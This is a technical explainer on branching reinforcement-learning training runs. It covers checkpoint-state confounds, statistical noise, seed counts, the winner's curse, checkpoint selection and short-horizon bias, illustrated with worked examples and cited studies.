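# Can short branches of a reinforcement learning run predict the long-run effect of a training change?

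## How a training run is branched and its candidates compared

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. A training run can last days or weeks, and the team running it often wants to change something partway through, such as the learning rate, the reward or the mix of tasks. Branching is one way to choose between such interventions. The team saves the run, starts several short continuations from the saved state, each with a different intervention, and carries on from the one that scores best. Population-based training automates a version of this by regularly replacing the worst of many parallel copies with altered copies of the best. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) and *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) use language models to propose the interventions. All of these methods rely on a short continuation revealing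 something about the end of the run.

### Policy, reward and self-made data

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard formulation, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The goal is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

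Unlike ordinary supervised learning, which uses a fixed dataset, reinforcement learning trains on data produced by the policy's own actions, so every change to the policy also changes the data it learns from next. Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million interactions later, the agent had still not recovered.

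*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a small mathematical example of the same loop. A policy that always picks option S fits its internal representation to S. With that representation, S returns 0 and the alternative, E, returns −0.5, so the policy keeps picking S, even though E would return 0.5 once the representation adapted to it. An intervention therefore affects training directly through the updates and later through the data that the altered policy collects. A short branch may capture little of the later effect.

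### The language-model version

Language models fit the same scheme. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the state and the model's reply as the action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the reply. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) give a mathematics answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and they score code by the fraction of test cases it passes.

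The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes answers with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits the incentive for large changes. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses four prompts per step with eight answers each, or 9,600 answers over a 300-step run.

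Three further quantities come up constantly:

- Policy entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. When it collapses, the answers in a group become alike and GRPO has little left to compare. Liu and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choices more random, only delayed the collapse.
- The KL penalty subtracts from the objective a multiple β of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.
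- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Liu and colleagues estimate pass@1 on mathematics, coding and science questions from 16 samples per question. A model that gets 4 of 16 right has a pass@1 of 25% and an estimated pass@4 of about 73%, so the choice of k can change which branch looks better.

### The procedure

1. Choose a checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume. Some teams branch on a fixed timetable, others when progress stalls.
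2. Copy the checkpoint once for each candidate, and once more for the control.
3. Apply one intervention to each branch. If a branch changes both the learning rate and the data mix, its score cannot show which of them mattered.
4. Leave one copy as it was. This no-change control shows where the run was heading anyway. Without it, ordinary progress looks like the effect of the intervention.
5. Train every branch for the same number of steps, the branch horizon.
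6. Score all branches on the same held-out tasks with the same yardstick. Training reward will not do if the reward is the thing that changed. Wu and colleagues switch their added reward terms off for evaluation for this reason.
7. Promote or reject. Greedy promotion takes whichever branch has the best short-run score. A stricter gate asks a candidate to beat the control by some margin.
8. Continue from the chosen branch and repeat at the next checkpoint. The chosen segments, joined end to end, make up the mainline.

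### What a copy carries over

A checkpoint can hold more than weights, and systems differ in how much of it they restore. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides a run's state into the weights, the runtime state and the configuration, and restores the first two from the checkpoint on resuming. Fang and colleagues reload only the weights, so the optimiser and the position in the data start afresh. This lets them change the batch size or even the type of optimiser at a branching point, and keeps unsuitable momentum from the old settings out of the new branch.

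| Part of the state | What it holds | What happens to a branch without it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser state | Running averages of past gradients | The first updates differ in size and direction |
| Schedule and step counter | The place in a warm-up or decay of the learning rate | The branch may repeat a warm-up or jump to a higher rate |
| Replay buffer | Stored experience for reuse | The agent must gather its data again |
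| Data position | Which prompts the run has already used | The branch may see old prompts again |
| Random states | The sequence of draws for sampling and for the environment | The branch meets different tasks and writes different answers |
| Reference model | The policy from which the KL penalty measures distance | The penalty may restart from zero |

If the altered branch goes through any of these resets and the control does not, the effect of the reset can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. This happens easily because the control may be the old job left running while the other branches restart from disk.

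The evidence on the optimiser is mixed. The usual choice, Adam, keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) cleared both averages each time the game-playing agent Rainbow refreshed its learning target. On 12 Atari games with ten seeds each, the reset alone often raised the score. The stored gradient average pointed roughly the same way as the current gradient just before a refresh (a cosine similarity of 0.39), but the similarity fell to practically zero just after it, so the old average was no longer useful.

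Nikishin and colleagues saw no such gain when they reset only the optimiser, ten times per run, on four robot-control tasks. They attribute this to Adam's averages, which with default settings fade by themselves, one after about 10 updates and the other after about 1,000. The two results are compatible because Asadi and colleagues reset exactly when the learning target jumped, and kept doing so throughout training. The effect of a single reset probably fades over a long control run, but language-model branches contain too few updates to assume the same. In the Qwen runs of Tang and colleagues, which make four updates per training step, 1,000 updates take 250 steps, longer than many branches would last.

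In runs that use a replay buffer, the buffer matters far more. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied it and reset the last layers of the network, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. GRPO normally trains on newly generated answers and has no replay buffer.

Resetting the reference model can produce a gain by itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model drifts from a fixed reference until the KL penalty dominates the objective and progress stalls. A restart script that takes the loaded checkpoint as its new reference resets that penalty to zero, even if nobody intended it. Liu and colleagues did this deliberately when their first stage ran into trouble. They reset the reference and the optimiser together, kept every other setting, and validation scores kept improving. In later stages they combined such resets with other changes, including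 a rise from 16 to 32 answers per prompt, so we cannot tell how much of the later gain came from the larger groups.

Branches that share a random seed can still receive different data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a single global seed can give two agents very different data, because agents of different sizes use different numbers of random draws before the task begins. Similarly, if one branch samples 16 answers per prompt and the control samples 8, a shared random stream soon gives them different prompts. Using separate random streams for data order and sampling avoids this.

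The safest remedy for all of these confounds is to save and reload the control in the same way as every other branch. If an intervention requires a reset, an additional branch with only the reset separates the effect of the reset from that of the intervention.

### What it costs

Running k branches (including the control) for a horizon of h steps from each of m checkpoints takes k·h·m training steps. If the main run continues from the winning branch's final state, h·m of these steps would have been taken anyway, so branching adds (k − 1)·h·m. If the team instead returns to the checkpoint and applies the winning setting from there, all k·h·m steps are extra. Repeating every branch with r seeds multiplies the k·h·m total by r.

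Branch steps add up quickly. In their shorter budget, Wu and colleagues plan seven branches of 300,000 steps at each of two checkpoints, a total of 4.2 million steps, compared with 2.05 million for the mainline. A fair comparison with an unbranched run has to count the discarded steps too.

### An invented example

A team plans to train a small model on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps. At step 500, the model solves 40% of a held-out set. The team copies the checkpoint four times and trains each copy for 100 steps. For illustration, the last column shows where each branch would have ended if the team had trained it to step 2,000 with no further changes.

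| Branch | Score at step 600 | Margin over control | Score at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.0% | – | 50.0% |
| Learning rate doubled | 43.0% | +1.0 | 51.0% |
| KL penalty removed | 45.0% | +3.0 | 47.0% |
| Harder problems added | 40.5% | −1.5 | 53.0% |

The branch without the KL penalty gains five points, two of which the control also gains without the change. Greedy promotion picks this branch, but its answers later become less varied and it finishes last. Training on the harder problems would have been the best choice, although the model fails most of them at first. Running four branches for 100 steps at each of three checkpoints takes 4 × 100 × 3 = 1,200 branch steps. The mainline keeps 300 of them, so branching adds 900 steps, or 45%, to the run.

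### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Comparing a branch with its control can directly show whether the intervention helps over the next steps, at least for that checkpoint and horizon, if the copies match and the difference is larger than chance variation.

The team usually wants to know whether a change helps at the end of the run, and a short branch can give a different answer. Liu and colleagues compared sampling temperatures early in training. The model earned more reward at first with a temperature of 0.6, but with 1.2 it improved steadily from a lower start and overtook. In a branch that ended before that point, 0.6 would have looked better. Nikishin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they re-initialised part or all of an agent's networks while keeping its replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps on one task and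 rose above its old level on others. The reset would have looked harmful in a branch scored during the drop.

Whether a change would also help in another run matters to someone writing a recipe for others, but not to someone who only wants the best version of this one model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which runs with identical settings but different seeds gave learning curves that did not overlap. Runs that share a past can also diverge. Feng and colleagues restored the complete training state at step 150, kept the data order, and changed only the random sampling of later answers. They measured how often the model's answers acknowledged that an attempt had failed, a behaviour that did not affect the reward. By step 300, this rate ranged from 11% to 88% across ten continuations, while the share of problems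 solved varied much less. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical spread was smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The effect of a change can also depend on how the checkpoint was trained. Feng and colleagues tried a KL penalty that applied only to failed, well-formed answers. In runs trained with the penalty from the start, keeping it on after step 150 more than halved the spread of this behaviour between continuations, compared with switching it off. In runs trained without it, the reduction from adding it at step 150 was too uncertain to establish.

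Finding out whether an intervention works in other runs requires testing it on runs that were started separately. Branching at more checkpoints of the same run is not enough, because those checkpoints share one history. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) applies the same rule to interrupted training and does not count resumed segments of one lineage as additional seeds or independent replicates.

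## How prediction is measured, and what noise does to a short comparison

Testing whether short branches predict long-run outcomes requires each branch's short-run score at the branch horizon and its long-run outcome at the end of the full budget. Three measures describe how well these scores and outcomes agree across branches.

- Rank correlation compares the orderings as a whole. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau takes every pair of branches and subtracts the share in opposite order from the share in the same order.
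- Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the short-run score puts in the right long-run order. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, use it to test whether small language models rank training datasets as larger ones do. They note that it is Kendall's tau on another scale: accuracy = (1 + τ)/2. Guessing gives 50%.
- Regret is the long-run outcome of the best available branch minus that of the chosen one. It comes in the units of the outcome, such as percentage points of problems solved.

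The invented example in the previous section does badly on all three measures. The best and worst branches at step 600 had swapped places by step 2,000, while the other two kept theirs, so Spearman's correlation is −0.8. Only one pair in six keeps its order, which makes pairwise accuracy 17%. Greedy promotion ends at 47% when 53% was available, a regret of 6 percentage points.

Pairwise accuracy counts a swap between two nearly equal branches as heavily as a swap between two that differ by six points. Regret is closer to what the team cares about, but seven branches yield 21 pairs and only one regret value, so estimating regret takes more branching points.

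### From correlation to the chance of a right choice

A simple model links these measures. Suppose short-run scores and long-run outcomes are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which means roughly that both are bell-shaped and related by a straight line plus noise. For any two branches, the difference in score and the difference in outcome then also have correlation ρ, and the short comparison is right when both differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

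accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This follows from the formula for Kendall's tau in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009), τ = (2/π)·arcsin(ρ). A correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of about 60%, 0.6 gives about 70% and 0.9 gives about 86%. *DataDecide* (2025) found that comparing pairs of datasets with small language models gave the same order as models of a billion parameters about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81. Those comparisons used pretraining on fixed datasets, where the model's behaviour does not change the data as it does in reinforcement learning.

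Noise in the short-run score lowers ρ. If the true short-run effects of the candidates have a standard deviation of t and each score carries noise with standard deviation σ, the noise multiplies ρ by t/√(t² + σ²). With t = 1 point and σ = 2 points, the factor is 0.45. Even if the true short-run effects matched the long-run effects perfectly, the scores would then rank only 65% of pairs correctly. Averaging four seeds per branch halves the noise and raises the accuracy to 75%.

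Adding seeds cannot fix a comparison that measures the wrong thing, such as one that ends before two learning curves cross. For example, in the pretraining study *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, with three seeds each, and found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. Training the small model at a much lower learning rate than usual changed what the small runs measured, and so raised the Spearman correlation between its results and those of a carefully tuned larger model to above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

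### Why the best of several looks better than it is

Suppose a team tests six candidate changes against one control, and none of the changes has any effect. The seven scores then differ only by chance, so one of the six candidates will get the highest score 6 times in 7. The highest of six independent normal draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best candidate will therefore appear to beat the control by about 2.5 points on average.

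Requiring a candidate to beat the control by some margin helps, and LLM-ALSO uses a decision threshold of this kind. With seven independent scores and 2 points of noise in each, however, the margin must be about 6.5 points to keep the chance of promoting any useless candidate to 5%. A margin that large would also reject most interventions that really add a point or two.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses it for business experiments, including those where new options challenge an existing default, the equivalent of the no-change control. The paper distinguishes how much the winner's score overstates the winner's true average from how much it overstates the best option's true average. Suppose the winner scored 45, its true average is 43, and the best option's true average is 44. The two errors are then 2 points and 1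 point, and the difference between them, 1 point, is the regret.

In their simulations, choosing the candidate with the highest observed average did best at keeping regret low, but estimating the winner's true value often needed a correction. This suggests that choosing the branch with the highest score can be sensible even when that score is a poor estimate of the gain. Corrections also add variance, which can make it harder to tell whether the winner beats the default. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that allows for dependence between candidates, which matters when several branches share a control. A simpler remedy is to rerun the winner and the control with new seeds and score them on new questions.

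A branch that wins by luck can still have a lasting advantage. Its random draws during training may have led to better weights, which the mainline keeps when it continues from the branch's final state. If the branch scored well only because the test questions happened to suit it, the advantage disappears on new questions. A team could therefore gain a little by keeping the best of seven branches that differ only by chance, then wrongly credit the winner's intervention.

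### What picking the best is worth

A branch whose short-run score lies z standard deviations above average has an expected long-run outcome ρz standard deviations above average. The expected gain from picking the top scorer among k candidates is therefore

gain = ρ × (spread of long-run outcomes) × (expected maximum of k standard normal draws).

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives this result for any position in the ranking. With six candidates, a spread of 2 points and ρ = 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 2 × 1.27 = 0.76 points. A perfect predictor would gain 2.53 points, so the expected regret is 1.77 points.

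| Correlation ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Gain, best of 2 | Gain, best of 6 | Gain, best of 20 | Expected regret, best of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.68 | 1.52 | 2.24 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.02 | 2.28 | 3.36 | 0.25 |

Gains and regret are given in points, for a spread of 2 points. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, while going from six candidates to twenty raises it by less than half. A team with a weak predictor and some spare compute will therefore usually gain more by lengthening or repeating its branches than by adding candidates.

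The gain is relative to the average candidate. If the old settings were already well tuned and the average candidate ends 1 point below the control, promoting the best of six at ρ = 0.3 gives a result about a quarter of a point below the control on average. Individual results also vary widely, and at ρ = 0.3 the promoted branch finishes below the average candidate roughly one time in three.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

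The standard calculation asks how many repetitions would reliably reveal a true difference Δ between two arms, meaning two settings under comparison. "Reliably" usually means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detection (the power) when there is one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain the reasoning for deep reinforcement learning and warn that the error rates shift when the data break the assumptions of the test. The usual approximation is

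n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² seeds per arm.

With 2 points of noise per branch and a true difference of 1 point, this gives 2 × 4 × 7.84 = 62.7, or 63 seeds per arm. Running seven branches of 100 steps with 63 seeds each takes 44,100 steps at a single checkpoint, 22 times the length of the 2,000-step example run. Halving the true difference quadruples the number of seeds. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, puts the noise at 5 points and calculates 16 seeds for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about a hundred for 2 points.

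Choosing takes far fewer seeds than proving. The next table assumes 2 points of noise per branch.

| Seeds per arm | Chance that a branch truly better by 1 point scores higher | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 76% | 4.0 points |
| 16 | 92% | 2.0 points |
| 63 | 99.7% | 1.0 point |

The upper rows are good enough for a team that only needs to choose somewhat better than a coin toss, but not for one that wants to report that the intervention works.

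Pairing the two arms by seed can reduce the noise in a comparison. If the shared randomness moves both scores in the same direction, the noise partly cancels in the difference. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with its own method, VEPO, on three shared seeds. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of those differences is about 0.2, but it would be about 0.8 if the two methods' scores varied independently. Three pairs are too few to estimate the reduction precisely, and pairing helps only while both arms see the same data, which a shared seed does not guarantee.

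Very small samples also limit what a test can show. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests paired differences by computing how often randomly flipping their signs would give a total at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs have only eight sign patterns, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, however consistent the results are. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs. The paper also treats the training seed as the unit of replication, because 200 test questions put to one trained model still measure only one training run.

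### How noisy language-model training is

The σ in the seed calculation should be the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same configuration. Published values vary widely with the benchmark used. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran two GRPO configurations three times each. Accuracy averaged over several mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.9 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 4-billion one. On AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, the standard deviations were 2.0 and 5.1 points, respectively. If these figures are accurate, detecting a 1-point difference with the 4-billion model would take one seed per arm for the average and about 400 for AIME. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be half as large or six times as large.

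Comparing two methods on a single benchmark can rank them in the wrong order. In the original runs of *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), GRPO scored 26.5% on the 2024 AIME problems and another algorithm, VC-PPO, scored 25.8%. With two more seeds for each, VC-PPO led by 26.2% to 25.1%. On the average of six benchmarks, every VC-PPO run beat every GRPO run. A branch comparison based on AIME alone could easily have favored the weaker method.

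Part of this noise comes from scoring. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems varied by up to 15 percentage points. Using more questions and more samples per question reduces scoring noise without further training.

Scoring a model repeatedly does not reduce the noise from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. The confidence intervals in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) accounted only for the choice of problems. Adding the variance between two control runs put the smallest detectable effect at about 3 points. Behaviour that the reward does not cover can be even noisier. Feng and colleagues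 found a median spread of 10 points in how often a model admitted failure. With that much spread, detecting a 5-point difference takes 63 seeds per arm.

Heineman and colleagues found that the variation in score between successive checkpoints of one run closely tracks the noise from different initialisations and data orders across benchmarks (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Verma rejects this variation as an input to the seed calculation. Both can be right, because the variation helps a team find and avoid noisy benchmarks but does not directly give the spread between runs. Heineman and colleagues' results also come from pretraining, which lacks the feedback between policy and data. They found that the ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither low noise nor a wide spread was enough by itself; for example, a stable benchmark is of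 little use for choosing between branches that all score alike on it.

### Which checkpoint gets the score

Picking the best checkpoint within a branch biases the result upward, just as picking the best branch does. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained the same 200-step GRPO configuration with two seeds. One run peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other peaked at step 200. Comparing their peaks would hide the first run's decline, and comparing them only at step 200 would rely on a single noisy reading per run.

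*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) directly measures how much the choice of checkpoint changes a run's score. The paper branches individual chains of reasoning, not training runs, but it compares four training methods on three models in mathematics and coding, for 24 runs in all. Its main results use the checkpoint with the best average score in each run. The paper also rescores all the runs under two other rules. Taking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average by 0.52 points over the main rule. It also gave higher scores than evaluating every run at a fixed common budget, by 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main rule therefore added about 1.3 points over the fixed budget.

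The largest conclusions were the same under every rule. For example, one of the new methods always led in mathematics on all three models. Smaller differences changed with the rule. On one model, two new methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed budget. In coding on another model, the four methods were within 0.8 points of each other, and a baseline took the lead at the fixed budget. Most branch comparisons involve differences of about this size.

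A validation score may also fail to pick a good checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares five rules for selecting one. The researchers trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on three mathematics datasets, with three seeds each. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. They scored each rule by its chosen checkpoint's accuracy on four other benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations of model and benchmark per training dataset.

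For models trained on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, picking the checkpoint with the highest validation reward was best in none of the 12 cases. It was better than taking the last checkpoint in 4 cases, worse in 6 and equal in 2. It did better after training on the easier GSM8K problems, where it was best or tied for best in 4 of 12 cases. The paper's rule, which averages recent training reward over the questions the model found most uncertain, was best in 9 of 12 cases on DeepScaleR, 6 on GSM8K and 5 on the third dataset.

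The evidence for that rule is weaker than the count suggests, because many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, and the rule's main parameter was chosen by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks. The failure of validation reward is more relevant here. The validation questions resembled the training data and the final tests did not, so a branch that improves on familiar problems may not do best on harder ones.

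Small test sets make all of this worse. Verma describes a search agent whose checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. With 500 questions in each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. For scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

A simple way to keep checkpoint selection from inflating a branch's score is to fix the scoring step in advance and use it for every branch. Another is to average the last few checkpoints, which improved predictions for Heineman and colleagues. A third is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and measure it on another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the test questions into halves, picks a checkpoint on one half and scores it on both. The gap between the two scores shows how much the selection inflated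 the result.

### Why seeds after a shared checkpoint are not enough

Extra seeds average out only the random variation that arises after branching, since all the branches share the checkpoint's history. *WinDOM* (2026), which studies models that locate buttons and other elements on a screen, started three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint with different seeds. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests. This is good evidence that training from that checkpoint is repeatable, but not that training from other checkpoints would be.

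Suppose the true effect of an intervention varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the noise in each branch score has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 63 seeds per arm from one checkpoint, the standard error of the estimated effect at that checkpoint is 0.36 points. As an estimate of the average effect across runs, the same result has a standard error of 1.54 points, and more seeds could not reduce it below 1.5. Running eight seeds per arm in each of eight independent runs takes almost the same number of branches and reduces the standard error of the average effect to 0.64 points.

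In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with an evolutionary search over programs written by a language model. They found standard errors of 0.5 to 1.1 solved tasks for repetitions within a run, and a larger spread of 1.86 tasks between whole runs. They used the larger figure to compare runs.

### Testing the predictor directly

The most convincing test runs every branch to the end, including the ones greedy promotion would reject. A team that finishes only the winners can't calculate regret or pairwise accuracy, because it doesn't know what the other branches would have achieved. Heineman and colleagues accept the same expense in pretraining. They note that training several large models costs too much for most development work but is necessary to measure how accurate the small-scale choice is. *DataDecide* did this for all 25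 of its datasets.

For reinforcement learning, the test could go as follows:

1. Start several independent runs, each with its own seed from the beginning.
2. At a step fixed in advance, copy each run into a no-change control and the same set of candidates, and save and reload all of them in the same way.
3. Score every branch at several horizons, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. One experiment then shows how accuracy grows with the horizon.
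4. Train all branches to the full budget with no further interventions, and score them on questions that played no part in the short-run scores.
5. Calculate rank correlation, pairwise accuracy and regret within each run, then average across runs. The margin of error should come from the variation between runs, because the 21 pairs from seven branches share branches and a common history.
6. Compare greedy promotion with two cheap alternatives, choosing a candidate at random and always keeping the control.

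The final scores are noisy too. Repeating some of the full-length continuations with a second seed shows how often two complete repetitions agree on the order of a pair. If they agree only 75% of the time, a short branch that matches the final order 70% of the time is almost as good a predictor as a second full-length repetition.

If each run is copied at step 500 into seven branches that continue to step 2,000, it takes 500 + 7 × 1,500 = 11,000 steps. Eight such runs take 88,000 steps, as many as 44 ordinary runs. A team might have enough compute to do this on a small model and then rely on the measured accuracy for larger ones, but it would also have to assume that the accuracy carries over.

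Even this design tests only one decision per run. When a system branches repeatedly, each new set of candidates starts from a state that its earlier choices produced. Testing the whole procedure also requires comparing complete branched runs with unbranched runs that receive the same total number of training steps, again with several independent starts of each.

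## Theory: why the best next step can be a bad long-run choice

Greedy promotion can pick the wrong branch even when the short-run scores are exact. The clearest demonstration comes from ordinary optimisation, not reinforcement learning. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that tune a learning rate based on results a limited number of steps ahead. These programs set the rate far too low for a long run, an effect the paper calls short-horizon bias.

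### The noisy quadratic model

The model replaces a network's loss with a bowl. Each direction i has one weight θ_i, whose best value is 0, and a curvature h_i, which sets how steeply the loss rises when the weight is wrong. Every training step uses only a sample of the data, so its gradient points towards a slightly wrong minimum c_i, drawn at random with mean 0 and variance σ_i². One step of gradient descent with learning rate α gives

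θ_i' = θ_i − αh_i(θ_i − c_i) = (1 − αh_i)θ_i + αh_i c_i.

Let A_i be the average of θ_i², the mean squared error in direction i. Squaring the equation and averaging removes the cross term, because the new noise is independent of the current weight:

A_i' = (1 − αh_i)²A_i + α²h_i²σ_i².

The first term is the old error that remains after the step, and the second is the noise that the step adds. The expected loss is ½Σh_iA_i plus a constant that doesn't depend on the learning rate.

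The greedy rate makes this loss as low as possible after one step. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

Σh_i²[αh_i(A_i + σ_i²) − A_i] = 0, and so α = Σh_i²A_i / Σh_i³(A_i + σ_i²).

The squares and cubes of h_i mean that the steepest directions largely determine the greedy rate. (The paper derives a longer formula that also chooses the momentum. This is the version with momentum set to zero.)

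### A two-direction example

Suppose the loss has a steep direction and a flat one, with h = (1, 0.01), A = (1, 100) and σ² = 1 in both. Each direction contributes half of the starting loss of 1. The greedy rate starts at 0.50 and falls to about 0.09 after 10 steps and 0.02 after 100. The table compares this greedy schedule with a constant rate of 0.5 and with a schedule that holds 0.5 for 900 steps, then follows the greedy formula for the last 100.

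| Steps | Greedy throughout | Constant 0.5 | 0.5 until step 900, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

The greedy run leads at first because its lower rate quickly reduces the noise in the steep direction. But it then barely moves in the flat direction, where its squared error is still 90 after 100 steps, compared with 37 at the constant rate. The two runs' losses cross at about step 50. By step 1,000, the greedy run's loss is roughly 70 times that of the run that lowered its rate later.

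The same thing happens with a branch. Suppose the team saves the constant-rate run at step 100 and tries cutting the rate to 0.05. After 20 steps, the loss is 0.21 in the branch with the cut and 0.32 in the no-change control, so greedy promotion would select the cut. If both then continue to step 900 and decay the rate over the last 100 steps, the cut branch ends at a loss of 0.08 and the control at 0.005.

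This reversal depends on the planned decay. If both branches kept their rates until step 1,000, the cut would be better in the long run too, by 0.09 to 0.17. The value of an intervention depends partly on what the team does later, which a short-run score can't reflect.

Wu and colleagues' paper suggests a remedy for learning rates, which is to decay the rate before measuring the loss. In the paper's quadratic problem, small rates gave a lower loss after a fixed number of steps, but larger rates gave a lower loss when a 50-step decay followed. In the branch example, decaying the learning rate for 50 steps in a throwaway copy of each branch gives 0.18 for the cut and 0.15 for the control, which ranks them correctly. A team could do the same with real branches by running some extra steps for each.

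### When the bias appears

Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature. If the curvature and noise are the same in every direction, the same rate is best for all directions, and lowering the error now never makes it harder to lower later. The greedy rate is then optimal for any number of steps. For example, in the steep direction alone, the greedy rate would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, leaving an error of 1/(k + 1) after k steps.

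The greedy choice is also optimal without noise, but only if it sets the momentum as well as the learning rate. Choosing both greedily is equivalent to conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest possible loss at every step. But in the two-direction example without noise or momentum, a learning rate of 1 followed by a rate of 100 reaches zero loss in two steps, while two greedy steps leave a loss of 0.24. Short comparisons of learning rates can therefore mislead even without noise.

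The paper tests the full method, with momentum, on a quadratic with 1,000 directions. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 ended with a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The optimised schedule hardly reduced the error in the steep directions during the first 50 steps, because it kept the learning rate high to make progress in the flat ones. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one.

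### Neural networks

The paper's first network experiment trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers fitted four decaying learning-rate schedules to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then trained with each for 20,000 steps. The 100-step schedule cut the rate much too quickly and left a training loss more than a thousand times that of the 20,000-step schedule. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule, fitted over 5% of the run, had noticeably worse test error than those fitted over 5,000 or 20,000 steps. By comparison, a 100-step branch in the first section's invented example covers about 7% of the remaining 1,500 steps.

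A second experiment adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The program looked five steps ahead and soon lowered the learning rate so far that training became very slow, and a rate set by hand did better. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise, but the program then chose rates so large that training became unstable.

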